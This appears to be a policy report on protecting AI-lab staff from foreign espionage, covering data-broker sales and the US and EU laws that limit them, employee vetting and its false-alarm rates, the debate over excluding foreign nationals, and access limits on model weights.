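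These cases don't show what share of requests brokers fulfil. An employer can measure this among its own staff by having volunteers record their listings before making the request and check again three months later. Brokers have good reason to comply, because the Act sets a penalty of $200 a day for each request they ignore. A broker that ignored requests from 500 employees for 30 days would risk $3 million in penalties.

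Some other states restrict sales even without a deletion request. From 1 January 2027, Delaware will ban sales of sensitive data, including financial information, unless the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). New Jersey's ban took effect in June 2026, but regulators have delayed data broker registration until spring and are considering complaints that the law is unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

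Maryland already has some of the strictest rules, but it can be hard to tell whether companies obey them. In August 2026 a coalition of privacy and civil rights groups complained to the state's attorney general that several companies were still selling Marylanders' location data, according to NPR's *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (2026). Two of the companies, Penlink and Thomson Reuters, denied breaking the law.

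### Phones and cars

Every smartphone can carry an advertising identifier, a code that lets different apps recognise the same phone. Brokers use it to join location records from several apps into one trail. Employees can turn off or delete the identifier in the phone's settings and deny location access to apps that don't need it. An AI lab can set this up on work phones, but most of the trail comes from personal phones, including those of people who live with the employee.

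These settings affect only future data, and they don't cover data collected by cars. In October 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $220 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by a coalition of state attorneys general that it had collected and sold data on drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without consent. According to Dechert (2026), the attorneys general alleged that some dealership employees had accepted the terms on customers' behalf, and that GM's app wrongly indicated to more than 370,000 drivers that they were not enrolled.

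If the allegations are right, an employee who checked the app would have got the wrong answer. An employer can at least cover cars in its advice to staff and suggest that they ask the manufacturer directly what data it holds about them. Licence plate cameras also collect location data, and drivers can't turn the cameras off. The companies in the Maryland complaint allegedly sold plate data to law enforcement, so a foreign adversary may find it harder to buy than phone data.

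### Property and company records

When someone buys a home in the United States, a local office usually records the owner's name and the address, and data brokers copy these records. In many states an employee can buy through a trust or a company whose name doesn't identify them. This works best if it is set up before the purchase, because transferring the house afterwards leaves the old deed on file. It involves legal fees and can complicate a mortgage or tax bill, so it makes more sense for someone who has received threats than for every engineer.

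Employees who run a side business or sit on a charity's board may have listed their home address in a public filing. They can often replace it with a business address, though earlier filings may remain available.

### What nobody can recall

Deletion requests don't remove stolen copies of a file, and a broker that deletes a record can't retrieve the copies it has already sold. The clearance files, insurance records and hotel bookings stolen in the last decade are permanently out of their owners' control, as are old passwords and chat histories from any later breach.

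Employees can still make the stolen data less useful by replacing a phone number or email address that links many accounts, and by closing accounts they no longer use. A credit freeze, which blocks new lenders from seeing someone's credit file, makes it harder for a criminal to borrow money with a stolen Social Security number, although it doesn't hide the number.

Address lists go out of date as people move. If each employee had a 10% chance of moving each year, a list stolen five years ago would be wrong for about 41% of them (1 − 0.9^5). The best time to help an employee with data removal is therefore just after they move or change phone numbers, before brokers connect the new details to the old record.

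### Two federal limits on sales abroad

Employees can't ask a company to delete a file they don't know exists, but two American laws limit whom a company may sell such files to.

The first is the Justice Department's data security rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025. It bars American companies from selling certain data to "countries of concern" and to people or organisations connected with them. McDermott's *Navigating The DOJ's Final Rule* (2025) lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macao), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

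The rule mostly applies to bulk data, which means data on more than a set number of people or devices. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives these limits:

| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological measurements, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
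| Device locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

Under the rule, each limit applies to all the data a company sells to one buyer over 12 months, so the company can't avoid it by splitting a large file into smaller sales. When a file combines several kinds of data, the lowest of their limits applies.

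The second law is the *Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which took effect on 24 June 2024. It bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing sensitive data about anyone living in the United States to a "foreign adversary country" or an entity that such a country controls. A Federal Trade Commission warning letter (FTC, 2026) lists these countries as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

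Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* notes that the 2024 Act has no minimum volume, so selling one person's record can violate it. In the version the House of Representatives passed, sensitive data includes health, income, bank balances, government identity numbers, private messages, religion, ethnicity, sexual behaviour and precise location. It also includes membership of the armed forces, but there is no equivalent category for people who work in AI.

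Neither list includes Saudi Arabia, despite the Twitter case. Both laws also let American brokers sell to ordinary American buyers, including rival companies and criminals whose websites look legitimate.

### A list of 3,000 employees

Suppose an American broker offers a company in Beijing a list of 3,000 employees of an AI developer. All of them live in the United States and each carries one phone. Whether the sale is legal depends on which details the list contains.

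| Contents of the file | Justice Department rule | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Names, home addresses and phone numbers | Allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Names and Social Security numbers | Allowed: below 100,000 | Prohibited |
| Names, income and bank balances | Allowed: below 10,000 | Prohibited |
| Names and debts | Allowed: below 10,000 | Unclear |
| Names and health conditions | Allowed: below 10,000 | Prohibited |
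| Names and precise phone locations | Prohibited: above 1,000 | Prohibited |
| Names, debts and precise phone locations | Prohibited: above 1,000 | Prohibited, at least for the locations |

The Act closes much but not all of the gap that the rule leaves. A plain contact list of any size stays legal under the rule, because the rule doesn't cover contact details linked only to other contact details. The Act doesn't name home addresses or phone numbers as sensitive data either. An adversary could use such a list to reach everyone on it.

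Data about debt is harder to classify. The rule counts debts and credit reports as financial data, but its limit doesn't apply to data on only 3,000 people. The Act names account numbers, income level and bank balances. A broker could argue that a credit score or a "likely to be in debt" label is none of these, though the FTC might disagree.

The Justice Department's rule gives less protection the more an adversary already knows. Someone who knew which 40 employees could reach the weights could buy their phones' locations without coming near the 1,000-device limit, and only the Act would restrict that purchase. The department set its limits with mass collection in mind, whereas an adversary looking for one useful insider wants the shortest list possible.

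Under the Act, a company that collected data directly from people isn't a data broker, so an app could sell its own users' locations without falling under it. The rule does cover such a sale if the file is large enough. The rule excludes data lawfully available from government records or widely distributed media, and the Act similarly exempts a company to the extent that it publishes information already available to everyone.

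The rule's volume limits don't apply when a seller markets data as belonging to current or recent federal employees or contractors, including the military. Nor do they apply to location data from places on the Attorney General's list. Places that support the government's national security work can qualify, so the Attorney General could perhaps add an AI developer's offices or data centres without Congress. This would protect location data from staff's workplaces, but not from their homes.

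### Resale through a third country

Suppose the broker sells the same list to a company in Singapore, which resells it to Beijing. The rule addresses resale, but only of data it covers. If the file contains the 3,000 phones' locations, the broker's contract must bar the buyer from reselling the data to a country of concern, and the broker must report any known or suspected breach within 14 days of learning of it. If the file contains only incomes, it is below the bulk limit, so the rule doesn't require that contract term.

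The Act doesn't explicitly address resale. If the company in Singapore is independent of China, the first sale appears to be legal. The company's resale to Beijing would seem to break the Act, since the definition of a data broker isn't limited to American companies. But the FTC would have to pursue a foreign firm over a sale abroad that it might never hear about. For a small file of financial data, selling through a third country therefore remains a practical way around both laws.

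The rule and the Act treat front companies in the United States differently. The rule treats a company organised only under American law as a US person, even if a resident of Venezuela owns half of it, unless the Attorney General designates it. The Act covers any entity in which foreign persons based in an adversary country own at least 20%, directly or indirectly. A broker that sold income data to a Delaware company owned by a firm in Beijing would break the Act but not necessarily the rule.

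The rule also bans deals structured to evade it. It applies to sellers who knew what they were doing or reasonably should have known, so a broker that overlooked an obvious front company can still violate it. A broker selling a military list of any size to a foreign buyer, as in the Duke study, must now get the buyer to promise not to resell it. The requirement does not extend to AI staff lists of any size.

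### Enforcement so far

On 9 February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers that had offered information about people's military status, according to Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026). The FTC told the brokers that it was not accusing them of breaking the law, and that violations of the Act could cost up to $53,088 each. If the FTC counted every record as a violation, a broker could face up to $159 million in penalties for a sale of 3,000 records that would bring in about $630 at the average price Duke paid.

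The grace period for the Justice Department's rule on bulk transfers of sensitive data ended on 8 July 2025. Breaking the rule can bring a civil penalty of $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule*. Wilful violators can face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

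Individuals can't sue under either law, but some have used the rule in court by arguing that a website had no right to record their activity if it did so to transfer the data abroad illegally. Mayer Brown describes a suit accusing Lenovo's American subsidiary of sending data on more than 100,000 people to its Chinese parent. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action that also relies on the rule, over data that Google allegedly shared with the Chinese retailer Temu. Such cases might discourage large transfers of advertising data, but they depend on the rule's bulk limits, so they offer little protection to the staff of one company.

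Brokers report that sales to these countries have continued. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that in March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center identified 33 brokers that had told California they sold or shared data with "foreign actors" in 2025. California's term covers governments and businesses tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Because the disclosures came from the brokers, they are good evidence that the trade exists, but they don't prove that anyone broke the law. A broker might have sold contact details or other data that neither federal law covers.

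Lawfare argues that the government already has the right tool in the Justice Department's rule. That may be true for bulk data, but to protect a few dozen people at an AI developer, the department would have to lower the rule's size thresholds or remove them for this group, as it already does for federal employees.

### Special protection for judges and officials

In 2020 a gunman killed Daniel Anderl, the son of the federal judge Esther Salas, at the family's home in New Jersey. The state then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop publishing their home addresses. Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022.

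Neither law covers AI staff. One argument for extending them is that some AI employees also face threats because of their work, and brokers sell their addresses too. But an engineer who claimed the protection would have to tell each broker that they belong to a protected group, whereas a judge's occupation is already public. Covering all employees of AI developers, rather than only those in sensitive roles, would reveal less about who has access. The law would also have to define "AI developer", which is harder to define than "judge".

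### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground to hold anyone's personal data, and the UK has kept nearly the same rules since leaving the EU. These rules apply whatever the size of the file, and they don't rely on a list of hostile countries. A home address counts as personal data even if it is public. A company that obtains data from someone else must normally tell the person the data is about within a month, and anyone can order a company to stop using their data for direct marketing.

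The broker would therefore need a lawful reason just to hold a list of 3,000 staff in London or Paris, whether or not it sold the list abroad. It would need further safeguards to send the list to a country without an approved level of data protection, which includes Saudi Arabia as well as China. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

These rights depend mainly on where people and companies are. A British engineer in San Francisco will find it hard to use them against an American broker that does no business in Europe. A colleague in London can ask a British broker to erase her record, but some of her details will probably remain public. Company directors in Britain can usually keep their home address off the public register, but anyone can pay a few pounds to see who owns a house in England.

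## Vetting staff before and after hiring

A developer that helps its staff remove personal records from sale may collect many of the same facts through vetting. Vetting can expose a planted applicant, and it may reveal a debt or threat that an adversary could exploit. But even a good check flags far more innocent people than spies, and private employers can legally ask much less than governments can.

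### How a background check differs from a clearance

Ordinary companies usually have a commercial firm check a new hire's identity, past jobs and criminal record, which takes days or weeks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these checks with US government clearances, which cover much more of a person's life.

| | Ordinary employer's check | US security clearance |
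|---|---|---|
| Finances | Often nothing, or a credit report for some jobs | Debts, missed payments, unexplained wealth |
| Foreign ties | The right to work in the country | Relatives, contacts, property, travel |
| Conduct | Criminal records | Arrests, drug and alcohol use, past breaches of security rules |
| Health | Very little | Some mental health conditions and treatment |
| Method | Database searches, calls to past employers | Long questionnaire, fingerprints, interviews, sometimes a polygraph |
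| Penalty for lying | Loss of the job | Possible prosecution as well |
| Usual time | Days or weeks | Months, sometimes years |

Officials judge the results of a clearance investigation against the 13 guidelines in *SEAD 4*, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)* lists the subjects, which include allegiance, alcohol and the use of computer systems.

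Under the financial guideline, unpaid debts count against a person, but officials can excuse those caused by illness, divorce or job loss if the person has handled them responsibly. Foreign ties are a concern "if they result in divided allegiance", as Tully Legal quotes the guideline, or if they leave the person open to pressure. Having a sister in Shanghai, for example, doesn't automatically disqualify someone. The personal conduct guideline covers lies on the questionnaire and secrets that someone could exploit, so hiding an affair can hurt an applicant more than admitting to it.

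Officials who decide on security clearances are supposed to weigh favorable information about a person along with unfavorable information. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US clearance investigations, calls this the "whole-person concept". In one case before DOHA, the Defense Department's office for clearance appeals, officials questioned a man's clearance because of his finances and foreign ties. An administrative judge considered the evidence and let him keep it.

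Clearances can take a long time, especially when officials have doubts. The Department of Defense (2019) describes an applicant for a position of trust who submitted his questionnaire in April 2016 and did not receive a statement of concerns about his finances and foreign ties until September 2018. Contested cases like his are unusually slow, but official figures are a poor guide to the normal wait. GAO, the US government's auditor, found errors in the timing statistics, some caused by a DCSA miscalculation, and found that part of the opening phase was not measured.

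To use this system, an AI developer normally needs a government agency or an existing contractor to sponsor it for classified work, and agencies normally give clearances only to US citizens.

### What continuous vetting adds

A check at hiring can't detect what an employee does afterwards. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, and prosecutors said he began copying its AI secrets in 2022, so even a perfect check when he joined would probably have found nothing. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told Mint that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what they do. Ding's case supports this criticism, although Nahum has a commercial interest in making it.

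The US Defense Department used to reinvestigate its clearance holders every five to ten years. Bertuca (2021), in *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, reports that the department had replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to changes. The programme now covers about four million clearance holders, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the government progress report *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*.

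Contractors under continuous vetting must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, ExecutiveGov reports. Databases record arrests and bankruptcies, but vetters have to ask contractors about new friendships with foreign officials.

The published results mostly count alerts rather than spies. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them, according to ExecutiveGov. The department graded 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, though even a high-risk alert may have an innocent explanation.

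Continuous vetting across the government produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for workers with security clearances. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would get about 57 alerts a quarter. It might get more, because the government has already screened out some of the people with serious financial or legal problems. A small team could investigate that many alerts properly, but only if the developer hires the team before buying the monitoring.

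A developer should also track the share of alerts that tell officials something they hadn't already learned from the employee or someone else, a measure used in *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. If employees have already reported most of what the software finds, the monitoring adds little, and the developer might do better to spend the money on making problems easier to report.

Continuous vetting did not prevent one of the best-known recent American leaks. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a top-secret clearance, began sharing classified documents in an online chat group in 2022, after the Defense Department had announced that all its clearance holders were enrolled in it. He wanted to impress his friends, a motive that credit records would not have revealed.

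### Why most flags point to innocent people

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and five of them are spies. It uses a check that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Innocent employees | about 250 | about 4,745 | 4,995 |

On average, the check flags about 254 people, and only four or five of them are spies, so a flagged employee has about a 1 in 57 chance of being a spy. The flag is useful because that is almost 18 times the average for the company, but more than 98% of flagged employees are not spies.

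For half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of innocent employees, or about one in 1,100. A second check of the same quality, applied only to those flagged by the first, would still flag about four spies and 12 or 13 innocent people, provided the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same credit file, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors.

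In a 2003 review, the US National Research Council gave the hypothetical example of testing 10,000 employees, including ten spies, with a polygraph. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Real checks are probably worse than the one in this example. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, both passed polygraph tests while they were spying.

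The number of spies is also a guess. Mint reports that after the arrest at OpenAI, Randy Watt, a security consultant, told reporters, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," but this is a rule of thumb. If only one of the 5,000 employees were a spy, about one in 280 flags would be correct.

A flag can therefore justify questioning an employee, but not dismissing them or denying them a promotion. The vetting team should first check that the record belongs to the right person, since names and addresses are easy to confuse. It can then ask the employee to explain the record, without telling their manager. If the flag is for debt, financial help may be the most useful response. Only separate evidence, such as unexplained copying of files, should lead to a formal investigation.

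The developer should also record how it resolved each flag, leaving out personal details. After a few hundred flags, it will know roughly how often its check is wrong, which it can't learn from the company that sells the check.

Checking fewer people reduces the harm. If the developer limits the same check to the 40 employees who can access the weights, about two people will be wrongly flagged instead of 250, and the team will have time to look at each case carefully.

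### What RAND asks at each security level

RAND's two studies list personnel measures for each security level. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the measures for protecting insights are in addition to those for protecting model weights.

| Level | To protect weights | Added to protect insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security training for new staff | No further personnel measures |
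| 2 | Regular training, practice phishing attacks | Exit procedures for leavers, whistleblower protection |
| 3 | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for staff with access | Screening of new hires in relevant roles, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | A reliability programme like that for US nuclear weapons staff, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors | Reporting of relationships that could lead to coercion, approval of foreign travel, mandatory holidays, review of publications |
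| 5 | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and staff with access | Staff cleared by a single country, tighter travel limits, possibly housing on site |

RAND's security levels first include staff vetting at level 3. Level 2 does not cover insider threats, though RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system protected only to that level. Readers therefore can't tell from a developer's claim to meet level 2 whether it vets its staff.

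Screening every six months at level 3 makes the false-alarm problem worse over time. If each round wrongly flags 5% of innocent people at random, an employee who stays for five years has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95^10). But the errors may not be random. If a student loan triggers the flag, the same people will come under suspicion every six months and have a good reason to leave.

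Some level 4 measures don't depend on judging anyone's character. One is mandatory holidays for employees with high privileges, during which a colleague does their job and may notice something odd. Everyone in the role must take them, so nobody is singled out. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, although some forms have deterred misconduct.

The level 4 surveillance programme is much more intrusive. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it, the developer would combine records of building entry, trips to risky places, unusual meetings and the content of staff messages. The experts they consulted agreed that personnel security was essential, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to research and company culture.

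Personal protection, which RAND includes at level 5, is one of the few measures that mainly helps the employee. It is meant to make people with access less likely to face threats or extortion. Bodyguards are expensive, but a developer below level 5 can still give a frightened employee the phone number of a counterintelligence specialist.

AI developers publish little about their own vetting. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits over fears of Chinese espionage. An OpenAI spokesperson has since said that the company's security team has experience in insider risk, according to Mint. Neither report mentions whether anyone repeats the checks after hiring, so outsiders can't tell if a developer meets RAND's level 3.

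### Should the government vet AI staff?

Gekker's team asked AI and security experts to rank priorities for the field. Government background checks for AI staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and didn't make the top ten for importance. The rankings came partly from a workshop of 14 people, so small differences in rank mean little.

Gekker and colleagues argue in their vetting chapter that commercial checks can't detect contacts with foreign intelligence services or a person's vulnerability to blackmail. As evidence, they cite Ding and the North Korean operatives who have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. These examples support better vetting but only weakly support clearances. A developer can catch many false identities by meeting recruits in person and checking their documents, and Ding's case is a reason to monitor staff after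 hiring.

The chapter proposes five kinds of project:

- legislation on security at AI companies that work for the Defense Department, such as Section 1627 of the 2026 defence bill;
- warnings from the National Security Agency's AI Security Center about how foreign states target AI staff;
- help for developers to qualify as cleared facilities that can handle classified work;
- internal systems modelled on clearances, with tiers of access;
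- personnel standards for RAND's level 5.

Warnings from the AI Security Center look like the best option because they don't require compiling new files on anyone. Facility clearances would let developers receive classified intelligence about threats, but they would mostly help staff who are citizens.

Gekker and colleagues also describe a narrower alternative, in which the government would run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The employer could learn about such links, which it can't discover on its own, without collecting anyone's medical or sexual history. But the government might refuse to explain a bad result. The employee then couldn't correct errors in the evidence, and the employer would have no way to tell a strong warning from a case of mistaken identity. Any such scheme would need an independent appeal, as clearance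 holders already have.

Several contributors to the report have declared financial interests. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes software for monitoring AI agents. Their disclosure says Irregular could profit from the recommendations on testing, audits, government partnerships and security standards. It doesn't mention vetting, although the proposed personnel standards overlap with that business. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

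### What private employers may ask

In the United States, an employer needs an applicant's written permission to get their credit report, and must ask for it in a separate document. If the employer wants to reject someone because of the report, it must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights. California also limits credit checks to certain kinds of job, including those with access to trade secrets, so a developer there can probably check the engineers who work on its models, but not its receptionists. Buying a profile from a data broker to avoid these rules would risk breaking the same laws.

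The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test. The law has narrow exceptions, including one for investigating a specific theft, but an AI developer can't use polygraphs to screen applicants. This is a small loss, given the false alarms in the National Research Council's example.

American disability law also bars employers from asking about an applicant's medical conditions before making a job offer, and limits such questions afterwards. An employer therefore can't copy the mental health section of the government's questionnaire.

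National origin means where a person or their ancestors come from, and it is legally distinct from citizenship. Federal law protects everyone, including people on work visas, from discrimination based on national origin. A developer that asks only its Chinese-born engineers about relatives abroad is probably breaking the law. It is safer to ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions, about specific ties rather than birthplace.

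A separate law bars employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. It doesn't give visa holders the same protection. An employer may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but not just because the employer thinks hiring only citizens would be safer.

Export rules complicate vetting because showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to their country. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals under those rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizen workers while trying to comply with export rules.

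In Europe, the GDPR requires employers to have a legal ground for collecting data on job applicants, whereas an American employer can usually collect a fact about a recruit unless a law forbids it. Applicants' consent rarely provides that ground, because they aren't really free to refuse. Employers can process criminal records only where national law allows it, and data on health, religion, politics or ethnic origin has extra protection.

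European staff can ask to see the data their employer holds about them. They have a right not to face serious decisions made only by a computer, so a developer can't let vetting software permanently remove someone's access without human review. In Germany, an elected works council may have to agree before a company introduces software that monitors staff. A developer with offices in San Francisco, London and Munich will therefore need different procedures in each, unless it applies the strictest rules everywhere, which might be simplest.

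### The dispute over foreign nationals

Those who want to restrict foreign nationals, including several officials in the Trump administration, argue first that governments have power over their own citizens. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and an engineer with parents in China may not feel able to refuse. Supporters can also point out that the US government already limits clearances to citizens, and argue that a leading AI developer's secrets are valuable enough to deserve the same protection.

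Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI in 2024, also called for "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances" in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Under current rules, a clearance requirement would exclude most foreigners, even though it isn't an explicit ban. The level 5 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would go almost as far, since developers would not routinely share their most sensitive insights with foreign-national staff. They present this as what it might take to stop the most capable states, not as advice to every developer.

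Opponents say American AI depends on the people such rules would exclude. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Excluded researchers would take their knowledge elsewhere, possibly to a rival in China. The United States lost Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in this way. It revoked his clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of communist ties, and he left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

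Opponents also cite the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to fight economic espionage. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT professor and American citizen born in China, then dropped the case. After a review, the department ended the initiative, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

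The initiative also led to convictions, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aircraft engine secrets. But excluding foreigners would not have affected Chen, so his case shows that suspicion of a nationality can easily become suspicion of an ancestry.

Some of the most damaging spies have been American citizens. RAND's examples include Montes and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, both of whom held clearances. Their cases show that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty, but not that citizens and foreigners are equally likely to spy. The main American studies of spies cover only Americans, so they can't compare the two groups.

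A ban would probably not remove every spy, even if its supporters were right about the risk. Suppose again that 1,900 of a developer's 5,000 employees come from China, and that each is five times as likely as each of the other employees to be one of the company's five spies. On average, about 3.8 of the spies would be among the 1,900. If the developer dismissed them all, it would lose 38% of its staff, and an average of about 1.2 spies would remain. The adversary could also target the remaining 3,100 employees.

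Citizenship restrictions are easier to justify for a very small number of roles. A developer that needs only 20 people to handle copies of its weights could fill those jobs with citizens who hold security clearances without losing much talent, if a government contract legally allowed this. For other staff, asking about specific pressures and limiting what any one person can copy seem better than excluding people based on citizenship.

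### The vetting file is itself a target

A full vetting file, like the findings of an exposure audit, is a profile that the employer compiles with the subject's help. It lists the person's debts, relatives, past mistakes and foreign contacts. Sending the files to an outside vetting company moves the risk of theft but doesn't remove it, since the intruders who stole the US government's clearance files used a contractor's login.

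The level 4 surveillance programme would create a record even more useful to an adversary, because it would show where staff go and what they write to each other. The people who run the programme would also be among the most valuable insiders to recruit, so they need at least as much vetting as the researchers they watch.

A developer can store much less than it collects:

- It can keep the result of a check, the date and the name of the reviewer, and delete the underlying reports when the law allows.
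- It can ask narrow questions. "Do you have debts that you can't pay?" produces a shorter file than a full credit report.
- It can have reviewers look at sensitive documents without copying them.
- It can require outside vetting companies to delete their copies too, and check that they have done so.
- It can keep the remaining files encrypted, away from the ordinary human resources system, and log everyone who opens them.

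American employers must generally keep hiring records for at least a year, and longer if someone files a discrimination complaint. They also need enough evidence to show that a rejection was fair. But many companies keep files for much longer. If 1,000 of a developer's 5,000 employees leave and are replaced each year, it will eventually hold files on 12,000 people if it keeps former employees' files for seven years, but only 6,000 if it deletes them after one.

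If only staff who can reach the weights get the six-monthly screening, a list of appointments reveals who they are, as with data-removal services. The developer can hide them by giving a wider group the same light check, such as a short interview, and running credit and criminal searches only on the few who need them. It should not extend those searches to the wider group merely as cover, because that would create more false flags and more files to steal.

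## Limiting what one compromised employee can take

Removing data makes staff harder to find, and vetting may catch a planted applicant or an employee under pressure. Access limits protect the developer when both have failed. If no employee can copy the model weights on their own, an adversary can recruit the right engineer and still not get the model. The limits also restrict someone who steals her login, because it gives them only the access she has.

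Limiting what one employee can take also protects that employee, since there is little point in threatening someone who can't provide what the adversary wants. The limits only deter adversaries who know about them, so a developer could announce that no single person can copy its weights, while keeping private who has access and how many people do.

### What a shorter list achieves

If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance per year of coming under an adversary's control, the probability that an adversary controls at least one of n people is 1 − 0.999^n. The probability that an adversary controls at least two is 1 − 0.999^n − n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1). The 0.1% rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one.

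| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the chance of at least one compromised insider by a factor of about 13. The last column applies if the developer uses two-person control, which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. With 1,000 eligible people, an adversary still has a 26% chance of controlling two of them. With 50, the chance is about one in 840, so the two measures work much better together than separately.

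The risk also grows over time. If nobody detects compromised insiders, the chance that at least one of 50 people is compromised reaches 22% after five years, and the chance that at least two are reaches 2.6%.

A short list of people with access is accurate only if it includes the administrators who can add others to it. Permissions should also expire unless someone renews them, because people change projects and rarely ask to have their old access removed.

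### How compiled data breaks the assumptions

An adversary with compiled profiles can choose the employee most likely to give in, whereas the table assumes that compromise is random. If one of the 50 employees has a 5% chance of being compromised because of a debt and a threatened relative, and the others stay at 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromised insider rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. The adversary may also need to make only one approach.

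In that case, removing ten of the other 49 people from the list would lower the risk only to 8.6%. Helping the one employee until she was no more vulnerable than her colleagues would bring it back to 4.9%. A developer can't identify that person reliably, so it should offer the help to everyone.

The assumption of independence is even weaker for two-person control. An adversary can look for two people who trust each other, such as former classmates or housemates, and public records often reveal such ties. Compromising one of them is enough if the other approves a friend's requests without reading them.

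If a compromised insider could get a colleague's approval this way one time in five, the chance of defeating two-person control with a list of 50 people would be about 1% a year, eight times the figure in the table. The developer can make collusion harder by having the system choose the approver at random. An insider with one accomplice among 49 colleagues would then have about a 2% chance of getting the accomplice as approver, and any other choice would send a strange request to an honest colleague.

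### What each security level requires

RAND sets out technical measures for protecting weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add separating projects to protect insights. The levels are cumulative, and Level 1 requires only basic access controls.

| Measure | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | Relevant staff only, which can mean a whole development team | Caps of 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | No new cap | Supervision of everyone who enters |
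| Two-person control | Not required | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several approve each full copy of the weights | Nobody can reach the machines alone or in a pair without further approval | Several people approve anything leaving an isolated network |
| Hardened interfaces | Not required | Software that makes copying difficult | Simple, specialised hardware on every outside connection | An isolated network or a tamperproof device |
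| Limits on outgoing data | Not required | For example, 1% of the weights' size a year for staff running their own code | For example, 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network |
| Separation of projects | Informal sharing with those who need to know | Formal compartments with access lists | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Separate staff for the most sensitive compartments |

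Level 3 caps three kinds of access separately. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system limits what comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. A senior executive, such as the head of information security, must also approve any full copy.

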